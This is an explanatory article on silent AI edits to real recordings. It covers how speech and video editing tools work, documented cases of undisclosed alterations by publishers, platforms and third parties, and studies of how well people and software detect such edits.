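# Disclosing AI edits to recorded speech and video

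## What counts as a silent AI edit to a real recording?

Broadcasters, film-makers and podcasters routinely edit recorded speech and video. They trim answers, remove coughs and ask actors to re-record fluffed lines. Editors can now also use generative AI, which is software that produces new sound or pictures after training on large collections of examples. With it, they can replace one word in an interview, make a calm sentence sound angry or redraw a speaker's mouth, while leaving the rest of the recording close to the original. The finished file mixes recorded and generated material, often with no notice to the audience.

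A *partial edit* changes some part or attribute of a recording and keeps the rest. A *silent edit* changes a genuine recording without anyone telling the people who rely on it. A *material edit* changes what a reasonable viewer or listener would take the recording to show. An edit can have any of these properties without the others, so it can be partial but announced, or silent but trivial. *Disclosure* means telling the audience, in any form, that someone altered a recording and how. The more familiar word *deepfake* means AI-made or AI-altered media that falsely appears authentic. It overlaps with these terms, but many deepfakes are not based on a genuine recording.

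### Editing, generating and cutting

*Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 survey, classifies a process as editing rather than generation if it starts from an existing recording and preserves selected portions of it. Whether the result is partial or full depends on how much of the signal, or how many of its attributes, the process manipulates. A single verdict of "fake" fits a fully generated clip, but any single verdict on a partially edited clip will be wrong about some of it, because the clip contains both untouched and altered stretches.

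An ordinary cut also starts from a real recording and can still deceive, but it only removes or reorders what the microphone captured. In a 2026 guideline for police forces, INTERPOL uses *shallowfake* for media distorted with basic tools, for instance by slowing footage down or splicing speech into a new order. It uses *hybrid* for mostly genuine material with a small AI-made insert, such as one cloned word inside a real sentence. Generative tools can add material that nobody recorded and hide the joins better than older techniques.

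Concealment matters because a cut in a video of someone talking normally shows. The head jumps from one position to another, which editors call a jump cut. Editors have long hidden these jumps. *PodReels* (2023), which describes a tool for making podcast trailers, offers two common methods: a slight zoom at the cut, and a reaction shot of the other person nodding or laughing. Both use only camera footage. MorphCut, a feature of Adobe Premiere Pro, smooths over the jump itself, but in the comparison in *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (2019), it failed when the speaker's head moved.

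Editors can now change many features of a recording. *SpeechEditBench* (2026), a set of tests for speech-editing systems, covers the words, the speaker's voice, emotion, speaking style, the speed, pitch and stress of particular words, non-verbal sounds such as a laugh or a sigh, and the acoustics, including the removal of noise and echo. Zhang and colleagues add the correction of mispronounced words and the replacement of background sound, which could make a telephone call seem to come from somewhere else. For video, *EditYourself* (Flynn, Paier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can redraw only the lips, the whole face or the entire head, and can generate the missing frames after someone adds or removes speech.

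### How the tools work

Splicing is the oldest method. An editor cuts, deletes or copies authentic material within a recording and joins the pieces, and the joins tend to leave small discontinuities or a mismatch in the background. With later tools, the editor still splices in the replacement word, but a model synthesises it in the speaker's voice.

Infilling removes the separate joining step. The model takes in the recording with a gap in it and the new transcript, then generates the missing stretch to fit the sound on both sides. For *PartialEdit*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to make more than 40,000 edited sentences with each of four tools, most of which differ from the original by one word. Software first lines up the transcript with the sound to find where each word begins and ends. A neural codec, a compression program that uses a trained network, then turns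 the waveform into tokens, codes that each stand for a short slice of sound. The tool blanks out the tokens for the old word, and a model predicts new ones from the new transcript and the surrounding tokens. The codec's decoder then turns the whole sequence, old tokens and new, back into sound.

A one-word change can alter an entire file because the decoder builds a new waveform from the tokens, which are a compressed summary of the sound. Every second of the output is a reconstruction, including the parts nobody edited. The loss is usually small. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT-SE*, passed clean, unedited speech through several codecs and then ran a speech recogniser on the results. The recogniser got 2.43% of words wrong on the original recordings, 2.64% after EnCodec and 5.43% after WavTokenizer.

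An editor can avoid rebuilding the whole recording. For the main version of its collection, *PartialEdit* cut the new word out of the decoder's output and pasted it into the original recording, leaving the surrounding audio unchanged. Pasting also seems to sound better. Software that predicts listeners' ratings gave edits made with the VoiceCraft model 3.80 on a five-point scale when pasted and 3.60 when fully rebuilt, against 3.88 for the untouched recordings. Pasting scored higher with all four editing tools.

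More recent systems combine several kinds of change. *dots.tts.edit* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes a model that works from a marked-up transcript. In its example, the user starts with "I thought the meeting starts after lunch today", replaces "meeting" with "concert", asks for a happy and excited tone on "starts after lunch", and inserts a pause before "today". The model makes all three changes in one pass.

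Video tools apply the same idea to faces. In *FacEDiT*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to restore hidden stretches of facial movement in ordinary videos, using the speech and the surrounding movement. To edit a clip, they alter the speech with VoiceCraft, blank out the matching stretch of movement and generate a replacement of the new length. Lip-syncing software works poorly when an edit changes a sentence's length, because it redraws the mouth over existing footage of the head.

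### Six edits to one sentence

Suppose a mayor says on camera, "We did not close the clinic, um, because of cost." An editor with current tools could make any of the following changes.

| Edit | Words | Meaning | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Remove a background hum | Same | Same, provided the tool makes no errors | Sound changes throughout |
| B. Cut the "um" and its pause | Only "um" goes | May change | A short stretch goes and the picture jumps; the rest stays as recorded |
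| C. Generate frames to hide that cut | Same as after B | Same as after B, with the cut now invisible | Picture changes around the cut; sound does not |
| D. Resynthesise a mispronounced "clinic" | Same | Same for most purposes | One word changes, or the whole soundtrack if a codec rebuilds it |
| E. Make the voice sound angry | Same | The mayor's attitude changes | Sound changes across the sentence |
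| F. Delete "not" | One word goes | Reverses | A fraction of a second goes; the picture needs repair |

The risk of Edit A depends on the tool. Some noise-removal programs estimate the clean speech from the noisy recording. Generative ones synthesise new speech that resembles what the speaker probably said, and they can produce fluent but wrong words when noise or echo is heavy. *PASE* (2025) names two kinds of failure, incorrect spoken content and a voice that no longer matches the speaker. Listening for sound quality may not expose these errors. In one comparison by Yan and colleagues, the system with the highest automatic score for sound quality also had a very high rate of wrong words. Removing a faint hum from under a clear voice carries little risk, but an editor cleaning up a recording of a mayor on a windy street would need to check the result against the original.

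Podcasters routinely make cuts like edit B, but the mayor's sentence has two readings, depending on whether there is a break before "because". With a break, it suggests that the clinic stayed open because of cost. Without one, it can mean that the clinic closed for some reason other than cost. The linguist Hirschberg describes the same pattern in *Pragmatics and Prosody*, using the sentence "Bill doesn't drink because he's unhappy". With a break after "drink", it means that Bill abstains because he's unhappy; without one, it means that he drinks for some other reason.

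The evidence for this comes largely from how people speak. Avesani, Hirschberg and Prieto (1995), in *The Intonational Disambiguation of Potentionally Ambiguous Utterances in English, Italian, and Spanish*, recorded four native speakers of each language reading such sentences inside short stories that fixed the meaning. The English speakers usually put a break after "drink" when Bill abstained and ran the sentence together when he drank. The experiment was very small, and its authors were among the speakers. A later project led by Yukiko Koizumi, *How universal or varied can the language processing mechanism be?*, listed in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, also found that native speakers pronounce the two readings differently.

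Cutting the "um" would not reliably flip the meaning, though. Hirschberg notes that listeners can take a run-together sentence either way if the context makes the meaning clear, so a viewer who walked past the open clinic that morning would not be fooled. The English speakers in the 1995 experiment also usually let their pitch fall at the end of the sentence for "he does not drink" and rise for the other reading, and the cut leaves the end of the mayor's sentence unchanged. The viewer most likely to be misled is one who knows nothing about the clinic and hears the clip on its own.

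Edit C adds nothing to what the mayor seems to say. To remove speech, Flynn and colleagues' system deletes the unwanted frames, adds random noise to the neighbouring ones and regenerates smooth movement across the gap. It works in blocks of eight frames, about a third of a second of ordinary video. After edit B, the jump in the picture was the viewer's only hint that something had been cut, and edit C removes that hint. The two edits need to be judged together, because an editor who judged edit C alone would probably pass it as cosmetic.

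Whether edit D is material depends on why people are watching. In a report on the clinic, replacing a garbled "clinic" with a clean one is immaterial. If the story is about the mayor's health, the garbling may be newsworthy. Edit E is material in nearly any setting, even though it leaves the transcript unchanged. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "I'm fine", which an editor could make sound sad or threatening without changing a word. A newsroom that checked a clip only against its transcript would miss such an edit.

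Edit F turns the mayor's denial into an admission and needs hardly any AI. An editor can remove "not" with a conventional cut, which leaves no synthetic speech in the file, and use a generative tool only to mend the picture. Comparing it with edit A shows a problem with rules based on the amount of change. Removing hum changes the whole soundtrack but normally leaves the message alone, while edit F reverses the message by changing a fraction of a second.

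### When an edit counts as fake

Zhang and colleagues generalize from cases like these in their survey. The same operation can fix a slip of the tongue in a podcast or change "I won the election" to "I stole the election", so the operation alone does not determine whether the result is harmful. They argue that an edit needs catching only when nobody disclosed it to a party who relies on the recording and it violates that party's trust in a way that causes harm. They contrast a disclosed correction of intonation in a podcast with an undisclosed change of identity in a fraudulent phone call. They conclude that whether an edit is fake depends on whether anyone disclosed it, who agreed to it and what the listener trusted the recording to show, none of which software can detect from the waveform alone.

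The last step is sound but limited. A waveform may contain traces of an edit, and comparing it with the original will reveal a missing word. Neither shows what caption appeared under the clip, whether the speaker gave permission, or how the listener uses the clip. The authors also apply this point to codecs. There is reason to flag a file that a codec rebuilt for someone who needs to know which stretches still carry the original signal, but not for someone who cares only about the words.

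Their condition on disclosure is weaker. Suppose the mayor's office publishes the clip after edits B and C with the caption "We removed a hesitation and smoothed the picture." The caption is accurate and specific, and every viewer reads it. Some may still conclude that the clinic closed, because the caption describes what the editor did but not what the sentence now seems to mean. A rule that excused every disclosed edit would excuse these. Disclosure protects the audience only if it addresses the point that the edit changed, and for a reversal like edit F, it is hard to see how a caption could do that without giving the original words.

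The opposite case supports the survey's view. A radio producer filters out the hum, tells nobody, and broadcasts the mayor's sentence intact. The edit is silent by definition, but it harms no listener because none relied on the hum. The same file could also be a court exhibit, though, and whether the edit does harm depends on who relies on the recording. A forensic examiner may use the faint trace of the electricity supply in a recording to look for cuts, and for that examiner the producer has removed evidence.

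The survey leaves open whose consent counts. The mayor may well have asked for edit D, which would settle any complaint the mayor might have about the synthetic word. But viewers did not consent to the edit and may have wanted to hear the original. Conversely, a broadcaster could fully disclose edit E and still wrong the mayor, who never sounded angry.

A test that depends on each listener's reliance is also hard to apply, because an editor has to decide before publication, when nobody can know who will copy the clip or what they will use it for. An editor can judge in advance whether an edit is material by considering what a reasonable viewer would take the recording to show. This standard will not cover every specialist user, such as the examiner with the hum, and for them the only remedy is to keep the original.

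Sound and picture alone cannot settle these questions, so the audience needs other information. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, favour detailed records of edits partly because it is otherwise hard to determine whether a change was material. Provenance metadata travels with a file and records where the file came from and what people did to it. A watermark is a signal in the sound or picture that people do not normally notice but software can read. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a recording and compares with a database, without adding anything to the file. Detection means searching the recording for traces of editing, and its success varies sharply with the method of editing. The detector in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) caught 31% to 37% of one-word edits pasted into the original recording, but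 all one-word edits when the whole file had gone through a codec.

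## Which undisclosed AI edits have been documented?

The known cases of undisclosed edits differ most in who made the change, which affects who could have told the audience and who holds the original. A *publisher*, such as a film-maker, a distributor or a government press office, issues the recording under its own name. A *platform* carries other people's recordings and may process them before viewers see them. A *third party* alters a recording that somebody else published and passes it on, often anonymously.

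### Edits by publishers

Morgan Neville's documentary *Roadrunner* (2021), about the late chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, includes three lines spoken in an AI-generated copy of Bourdain's voice. Neville also had many genuine recordings to use, from television, radio, podcasts and audiobooks. WWNO (2021) reported that he wanted the AI lines to blend in so well that viewers would never know the difference. In one scene, the artist David Choe starts to read aloud an email from Bourdain, and Choe's voice fades into what sounds like Bourdain reading the rest. Bourdain wrote those words but was never recorded reading them, so the tone of voice viewers hear is synthetic.

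Viewers learned that the documentary *Roadrunner* contained an AI-generated version of Anthony Bourdain's voice after Helen Rosner of *The New Yorker* asked its director, Morgan Neville, how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own email. Neville told her about the AI. He added that she probably could not pick out the other synthetic lines, "and you're not going to know". Pixel Envy's *'Roadrunner' Contains Undisclosed Generated Re-Creations of Anthony Bourdain's Voice* quotes Rosner's account, and NAB Amplify also reported Neville's remark.

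Many critics called the technique deceptive. In WNYC Studios' *Audio Simulation of the Late Anthony Bourdain's Voice Raises Questions*, a radio discussion, the technology journalist Karen Hao said people were angry because Bourdain could not consent and Neville had not told the audience. Hao contrasted the film with *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), whose director replaced the faces of persecuted gay activists to protect them. The director left a faint glow around the altered faces and, as Hao recalled, told viewers about the change at the start. Critics praised that film although it altered far more footage. The two films also differ in purpose and consent, so it is unclear how much disclosure accounts for the difference in their reception.

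The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong follows the same pattern, though it is a still picture. In January 2026 federal authorities arrested Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong has a neutral expression. About half an hour later the White House posted a version on X in which tears run down her face, with a caption calling her a "far-left agitator". The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) found no earlier copy of the crying version in image searches, which points to the White House as its source.

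The post did not tell viewers that the image had been altered. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reported that the image was highly realistic, had no watermark or other sign of alteration, and could be recognized as altered only beside the other version. Users on X objected, and reporters compared the two pictures side by side. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who had witnessed the arrest, said that she had not cried. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reported that Vice President JD Vance had reposted the altered picture. The White House did not dispute the alteration. Its spokesman Kaelan Dorr called the picture a meme and wrote that "the memes will continue".

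A reasonable viewer would take the edited picture to show how the prisoner behaved, because it was a realistic picture of a real arrest, posted by an official account. The edit would not have been material if every viewer had recognised it as a joke, but Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who praised the White House's social media team, did not claim that they would. In *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026), he expected people who spend much of their time online to recognise a meme at once, but thought that their grandparents might not, because the picture looks real. Lawyers disagreed about the effect on the prosecution. One defence lawyer told The Intercept that the picture could prejudice the case, while another expected no meaningful sanction from a judge.

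The evidence that Google's software made the picture is much weaker than the evidence that somebody altered it. Google's generators put a watermark called SynthID into their output, and Google invites the public to check files for it using its chatbot, Gemini. On 22 January The Intercept uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's photograph to Gemini. Gemini's result, which The Intercept published, was that, according to SynthID, Google AI had probably generated or modified the White House picture and its copy, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original.

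Google then said that it could not reproduce the finding. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that in the outlet's next test, Gemini called the crying picture authentic and described the woman in it as "stoic", without mentioning SynthID. Less than an hour later, Gemini did refer to SynthID and answered that the image was not made with Google AI. Google never explained the contradiction, and The Intercept revised its article and headline on 24 January.

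Either Gemini's original answer was a false alarm or its later ones missed a watermark, and outsiders had no other easy way to check. The word "stoic" fits Noem's photograph and not the altered one, so Gemini may have confused the two files. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) reported in July that Gemini had contradicted its own earlier result for the same video file. That makes a mix-up in January plausible but does not prove one. Noem's photograph and the White House's own response were enough to show that the White House picture had been altered, without SynthID. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid told CBS News that somebody had probably used AI to edit the picture, though it was not clear how.

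A month later, on 22 February 2026, the White House posted a 45-second TikTok with an altered clip of the ice hockey player Brady Tkachuk, after the US men's team had beaten Canada for Olympic gold. In the clip, Tkachuk appears to use an expletive about Canadians and say that he had to teach them a lesson for booing the American anthem. Tkachuk, who captains a Canadian team, the Ottawa Senators, told reporters that it was "not my voice and not my lips moving". Briceño (2026), in *TikTok shared by White House of U.S. Olympian Brady Tkachuk is AI-generated*, found the original footage, a February 2025 news conference with Brady and Matthew Tkachuk, and confirmed that he had not made the remarks. The White House did not immediately reply to Briceño's questions.

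That post did carry a label stating that it "contains AI-generated media", which TikTok sometimes adds automatically. But the video also included genuine footage of the team and the winning goal, and the label did not identify the altered part. A viewer could read the label and still believe that Tkachuk had spoken those words, while suspecting that the match footage was AI-generated.

*Together* (2025), an Australian horror film, includes a videotape of two men's wedding. In the version that the distributor Hishow released in mainland China, a woman's face replaces one groom's. The change probably involved AI, according to Bloomberg's *China Film Edit Alters Gender of Gay Character Via Face Swap* (2025). Some people noticed it at a screening on 12 September, according to PinkNews' *Horror film Together pulled from Chinese cinemas* (2025), but Bloomberg found that many noticed only after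 social media users compared the scene with the original. On 24 September Neon, the film's global distributor, said that it had not approved the edit and demanded that Hishow stop distributing the altered version, and the film left Chinese cinemas.

Viewers could fairly assume that they were watching the horror film its makers had shot, even though they knew the wedding in it was fictional, and the altered scene matters to the plot. A face swap replaces the couple without shortening the scene, whereas a censor's cut leaves a gap that an attentive viewer may notice.

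Viewers who paused Will Smith's concert video of August 2025 saw fans with melted faces and too many fingers, and some accused the actor and rapper of inventing his audience. Andy Baio, who writes the blog Waxy, believed that Smith's team had used AI to turn professional photographs of real audiences into short moving clips, as quoted in danq.me's *Will Smith's concert crowds are real, but AI is blurring the lines* (2025). PetaPixel's *Will Smith Used AI to Animate Concert Photos With Nightmarish Results* (2025) traced one of the photographs, which Smith had posted a few weeks earlier, to a festival in Nyon, Switzerland. The video showed real people with movements generated by software.

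Baio also found the Instagram copy noticeably better than the one on YouTube. He attributed the difference to extra processing by YouTube, so the YouTube copy contained two undisclosed edits, one by the publisher and one by the platform.

### Edits by platforms

In 2025 YouTube began to sharpen and clean up some of the clips uploaded to Shorts, its short-video service, without telling the creators or their viewers. The changes were small. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users' Videos Without Their Consent*, which draws on a BBC report, lists sharper wrinkles in clothes, skin that looked smoother or more textured, and ears that sometimes warped.

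Users discovered YouTube's undisclosed edits to Shorts by comparing copies of the same video. On 27 June a Reddit user posted screenshots of one video at different resolutions and argued that AI was adding or removing details. YouTube confirmed the practice in August, after Rhett Shull, a musician with about 750,000 subscribers, compared the same clip on YouTube and Instagram. He pointed out an "oil painting effect" on his face in the YouTube version, and his video drew more than 600,000 views. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using "machine learning" to tweak creators' Shorts* (2025), YouTube also altered videos on the channels of Shull's friend Rick Beato and the comedy duo Rhett & Link.

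YouTube called the processing a limited experiment. Its spokesperson Allison Toh told The Atlantic (*YouTube's Sneaky AI 'Experiment'*, 2025) that the enhancements "are not done with generative AI" and that the company was using "traditional machine learning" to remove blur and noise. Rene Ritchie, YouTube's creator liaison, compared it to what a smartphone does when it records video.

The Atlantic was sceptical, pointing out that "generative AI" has no strict technical definition and that some programs for sharpening video use diffusion, the gradual removal of noise that video generators also rely on. Diffusion could explain why the altered clips looked AI-made, but their appearance does not identify the software. Ritchie's definition did not settle the matter either, since it equated generative AI with "technologies like transformers and large language models" and did not mention diffusion.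 Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told the BBC that machine learning is a subfield of AI and that YouTube's wording looked like an attempt to obscure this.

Even if YouTube's description was accurate, YouTube did not disclose the edits. The company could fairly reply that it has always re-encoded uploads to play at different resolutions and that nobody expects a notice about compression, but compression mostly discards detail, and creators were complaining that software had redrawn it. The change was probably immaterial for most clips, but it mattered to an artist known as Mr. Bravo, who runs videos through an old VCR to give them an authentic 1980s look. The processing obscured the grain that was much of their point.

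Shull worried that viewers who saw the smoothed faces might think Shull had used AI, or that the clip was a deepfake. Creators cannot explain an edit they don't know about. YouTube did not tell the BBC whether creators would be able to turn the processing off. Music AI's *YouTube Reverses Course on Secret AI Video Edits After Creator Backlash*, a company news page, later reported that YouTube had promised an opt-out.

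TikTok had altered its users' faces four years earlier. Paper's *This TikTok Glitch 'Fixes' Faces Without Consent* reported that in May 2021 people, mainly on Android phones, noticed that their faces looked slimmer on the app's camera even though they had not switched on a filter. Neither they nor their viewers had been told. The app changed the picture as they filmed, so they had no unaltered copy for comparison. Some of them passed a hand in front of their face to see whether their face changed shape. Dazed's *TikTokers claim the app added a beauty filter without their permission* describes these tests, which showed an effect for some users and none for others.

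The effect stopped about two days after a reporter from *MIT Technology Review* asked TikTok about it, and the company acknowledged an issue. If it was a bug, as the press called it, TikTok may not have known there was anything to disclose. Complaints came back in 2023, when a user who sells beauty products and says she never uses filters found automatic retouching among the app's default settings. PetaPixel's *TikToker Notices Something Strange About Her Face in the App's Camera* (2023) reports that she turned it off.

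Device makers can do the same thing before a picture reaches any platform. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, recalls that the Smart HDR feature on new iPhones in 2018 smoothed people's skin. Apple later called this a bug and reversed it. Koskie also cites a case involving a publisher, Australia's Nine News. In 2024 it showed an AI-modified photograph of the politician Georgie Purcell with a bare midriff, which her clothes had covered in the original, without telling viewers of the change.

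### Edits by third parties

In January 2026 federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis, and several bystanders filmed it. One genuine video shows the moments before the shooting, but it is dark and blurred. Someone used an AI tool to make a frame from 1 minute 3 seconds into the video clearer. The result spread on X, Instagram, Facebook and Threads, where many people took it for a photograph.

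An AI tool used to enhance a frame of immigration officers' scuffle with Alex Pretti filled the blur with objects the camera had not recorded. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, laid the enhanced image over the original frame and found a kneeling agent with no head or hands, a boot that had turned into a chunk of ice, and a hand with a crisp wedding band where the agent's head should have been. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) also found a leg that had merged with a gun on the ground. The former Sky News presenter Kay Burley shared the picture as a "deeply troubling image". When a user told Burley that it was AI-generated, Burley replied that "Words matter" and pointed to the difference between a photo and an image.

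The picture then reached the US Senate. On 29 January, Senator Dick Durbin displayed it during a speech condemning the killing, and posted a video of the speech. Users on X pointed out the alteration. The next day, Durbin's office told AFP that staff had not realised the picture "had been slightly edited" and regretted the mistake, according to The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026). "Slightly" understated the change, since the edit had removed a man's head. The picture appeared again on 10 February, behind Representative Bennie Thompson at a House committee hearing, according to *Top Dem Uses Fabricated AI Photo Of ICE* (2026) in The Federalist, a partisan outlet.

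Durbin used the picture to criticise the agents, but some social media users claimed that the sharpened frame showed a weapon in Pretti's hand. AFP's analysis of verified footage showed a phone, and Thompson's review of the original videos established that an agent had already disarmed Pretti by then. Whether Pretti was holding a gun was the central dispute about the shooting. The original frame was too blurry to show clearly what he was holding, and the sharpening added false detail. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) reported that the cable channel MS NOW also aired an altered portrait of Pretti without realising that someone had edited it.

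The best-documented third-party edits to recorded speech in 2025 promoted food supplements. David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool who studies children's health and inequality, had spoken at a public health conference and before a parliamentary committee. A TikTok account altered footage of both appearances so that he seemed to discuss the menopause and recommend a probiotic. The account did the same to Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, in eight videos. It made the videos without either man's knowledge. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) reports that Taylor-Robinson found out on 11 August, when a colleague emailed to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok.

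TikTok first told the university that it had found no violation. After Taylor-Robinson and his children complained, it decided that the videos did break its rules, but only limited their reach. It banned the account after Full Fact wrote to it on 24 September, by which time the most popular video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error. Wellness Nest, the company whose products the videos recommended, said it had no connection with such accounts, and Full Fact could not establish who ran them. According to The Guardian's *AI deepfakes of real doctors spreading health misinformation on social media* (2025), Full Fact uncovered hundreds of videos of this kind, all of which used real footage.

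Other third parties have avoided having to match lips to new words by taking the speaker off the screen. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes a Fox News interview with Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, about immigration. Russian sources posted a version on Telegram in which a fake voiceover begins when the picture cuts away to other footage. The fake voice tells President Joe Biden to learn from Vladimir Putin. Fox News and the governor's office confirmed that Abbott had mentioned neither man in the original.

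The Insider found the same technique in a series of videos of academics. Each opens with the real person introducing themselves and continues in a cloned voice. In one, the British historian Ronald Hutton talks about folklore until a portrait of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, fills the screen, and the cloned voice calls him a vampire. The University of Bristol, where Hutton works, analysed the video at The Insider's request and confirmed the use of AI. The genuine opening makes the rest seem more credible, and a viewer who checked only that part would find nothing wrong.

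### Why the record is skewed

Most of these edits came to light because someone could compare the altered version with another. Shull had a second copy on Instagram, Noem had posted the arrest photograph, Tkachuk's news conference was a year old, and the Pretti video had been widely shared on social media. The same is true of edits made without AI. The BBC's *Panorama* programme spliced together parts of a Donald Trump speech, and anyone could check the result against the full speech.

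An edit that fools everyone goes unreported, and the edits in *Roadrunner* nearly did. Rosner caught the synthetic reading of the email because it was odd that a recording of it existed. The other synthetic lines raised no such question, and Neville was confident that viewers would not find them. If he had answered Rosner vaguely, the case might never have been documented.

An undisclosed edit is easier to detect when someone other than the editor has the original. A third party usually edits footage that somebody else has already published, so the original stays in circulation and the forgery is relatively easy to check. When a platform processes uploads, the people who made them still have the originals and can notice a difference. A publisher, however, may hold the only copy. If Noem had not posted first, the White House picture would have been the official image of the arrest, and only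 the accounts of Levy Armstrong and her lawyer would have contradicted it. Publishers therefore probably make a larger share of undisclosed edits than the known cases suggest.

The known cases also tend to involve famous people, political quarrels and crude mistakes. People are more likely to notice a headless agent than a single replaced word in a local radio interview. The interviewee might notice the word but, unless someone else had recorded the conversation, would have only their memory as evidence. The changes to Shorts were visible in June 2025 but became news only after a musician with a large following drew attention to them.

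Viewers sometimes suspect AI where experts find no evidence of it. In September 2025, many viewers called Donald Trump's video address on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk a deepfake because of a glitch in the footage. Experts found signs of joined takes and no evidence of generative AI, according to EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns*. One film-maker, quoted in PetaPixel's *Video Editors Explain Glitch in Trump's Address to the Nation* (2025), thought the editor had used a morph cut to hide the join. That would still be an undisclosed edit of a kind, but nobody could tell what it had removed without the raw footage.

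Lists of AI failures in the press have the same bias. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, keeps a running tracker for the trade publication Press Gazette and asks readers to send in missing cases. One newspaper on it discovered that a columnist was fake only when the name on an invoice did not match. Such a tracker includes only the cases that someone discovered, many of them by luck. To estimate how often publishers edit speech without disclosing it, a researcher would have to compare a sample of raw recordings with the published versions, and would need the publishers' cooperation to get the recordings.

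## Can people or software catch an edit nobody disclosed?

Most known cases came to light because somebody could compare the altered copy with another one, but an ordinary viewer has only the altered copy. If the edit could be detected from that copy alone, a disclosure rule would largely enforce itself, because editors who kept quiet would expect to be caught. Otherwise, the rule depends on the editor's honesty or on records made at the time of the edit. In tests from 2025 and 2026, people missed many of the subtler edits and mistook many genuine recordings for fakes. Software did much better, but mainly on the kinds of editing it had been trained to detect.

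### What people notice

The listening tests on partly edited speech are small. In *Detecting the Undetectable*, Huang, Kuo and colleagues (2025) asked 17 listeners to rate 60 short clips each on a five-point scale, from certainly edited to certainly untouched. Twenty clips were genuine, 20 contained a pasted-in replacement word, and 20 contained an infilled word, generated to fit the sound on either side. Listeners found the infilled words harder to catch than the pasted ones. These ratings are not detection rates, so they do not show how far the listeners beat chance.

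In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three forensic voice examiners who routinely compare speakers for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. Some of the recordings had four sentences, one of them spoken by a cloned voice. When the clone came from a 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs, the examiners caught 7 of 18 cloned sentences in English. Tossing a coin for each sentence would have caught about nine. In Czech, their working language, they caught 5 of 8. They caught nearly all the sentences made with YourTTS, an open-source tool from 2022.

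The Czech total combines the results of two examiners who made opposite kinds of errors. One missed three of the four ElevenLabs sentences but never called a genuine sentence synthetic in the unaltered recordings. The other caught all four but also called 7 of the 12 genuine sentences around them synthetic. Both marked nearly all their wrong answers as low-certainty, so in a real case they might have declined to give an opinion.

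The first examiner then worked through the Czech recordings with the usual casework tools, knowing that some were partly synthetic, and did not flag three of the four that contained an ElevenLabs sentence. Those tools estimate how strongly a voice matches a trusted sample. A good clone matches well, and one cloned sentence among three real ones can leave the overall match strong. The sample of two examiners and four Czech speakers is too small to show how often this happens.

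People did better with video. In *FakeParts*, Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025) showed 80 people 20 clips each. Viewers called 58.8% of the clips fake when software had removed an object, 61.2% when it had swapped a face and 67.6% when it had generated the frames between two real ones. They also called 24.2% of genuine clips fake. They could therefore tell edited clips from genuine ones to some extent, but they missed roughly two in five of the subtler edits. The paper's abstract says human detection fell by over 30% compared with wholly generated video, but its results show a much smaller gap, with viewers calling 70.0% of partial edits fake against 76.6% of wholly generated clips. Easy cases, such as animals in altered colours, raise the average for partial edits.

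Newer video tools may have narrowed the viewers' advantage. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) asked 212 undergraduates and 13 specialists to judge 22 clips, 12 of them AI-made or AI-altered. Participants were right 55% of the time, the same score they would have got by answering "fake" every time. Both groups did worst on real footage that software had extended with generated frames, where undergraduates were right about 40% of the time and specialists 29%. No category had more than four clips, so these last two figures reflect the particular clips as much as the technique.

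People seem to detect edits to still pictures partly from changes outside the edited area. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people identified 63.8% of pictures in which software had regenerated one area. That process also leaves faint changes across the rest of the picture. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edited area, the figure fell to 56.2%.

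Listeners also mistake genuine speech for fake, which can harm honest broadcasters. The largest recent figures come from wholly synthetic speech. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong plausibly attribute the fall to growing scepticism, but some of the newer game's genuine speech came from collections that did not exist in 2021, and some of those clips may be harder to judge.

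### Whether, where and with which tool

Software can be used to check whether a file has been altered (*detection*), mark the altered stretches (*localisation*), and identify the tool that made each one (*source tracing*). Researchers call source tracing diarization when it divides one recording among several tools. Source tracing could help a news desk link a series of doctored clips to one maker, but Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of partially edited audio, call it "comparatively underexplored", particularly for long recordings with several speakers and several edits. Most published results concern detection and localisation.

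Many detectors give one result for the whole file, so they can miss a short edit. Suppose a politician speaks for 30 seconds and one half-second word is synthetic. A detector might give that half-second a score of 0.95, where 1 means certainly synthetic, and the other 59 half-seconds 0.02 each. The average for the file is under 0.04, which would suggest an unedited recording. Real detectors combine their evidence in more complicated ways, but the genuine speech can still outweigh the edit.

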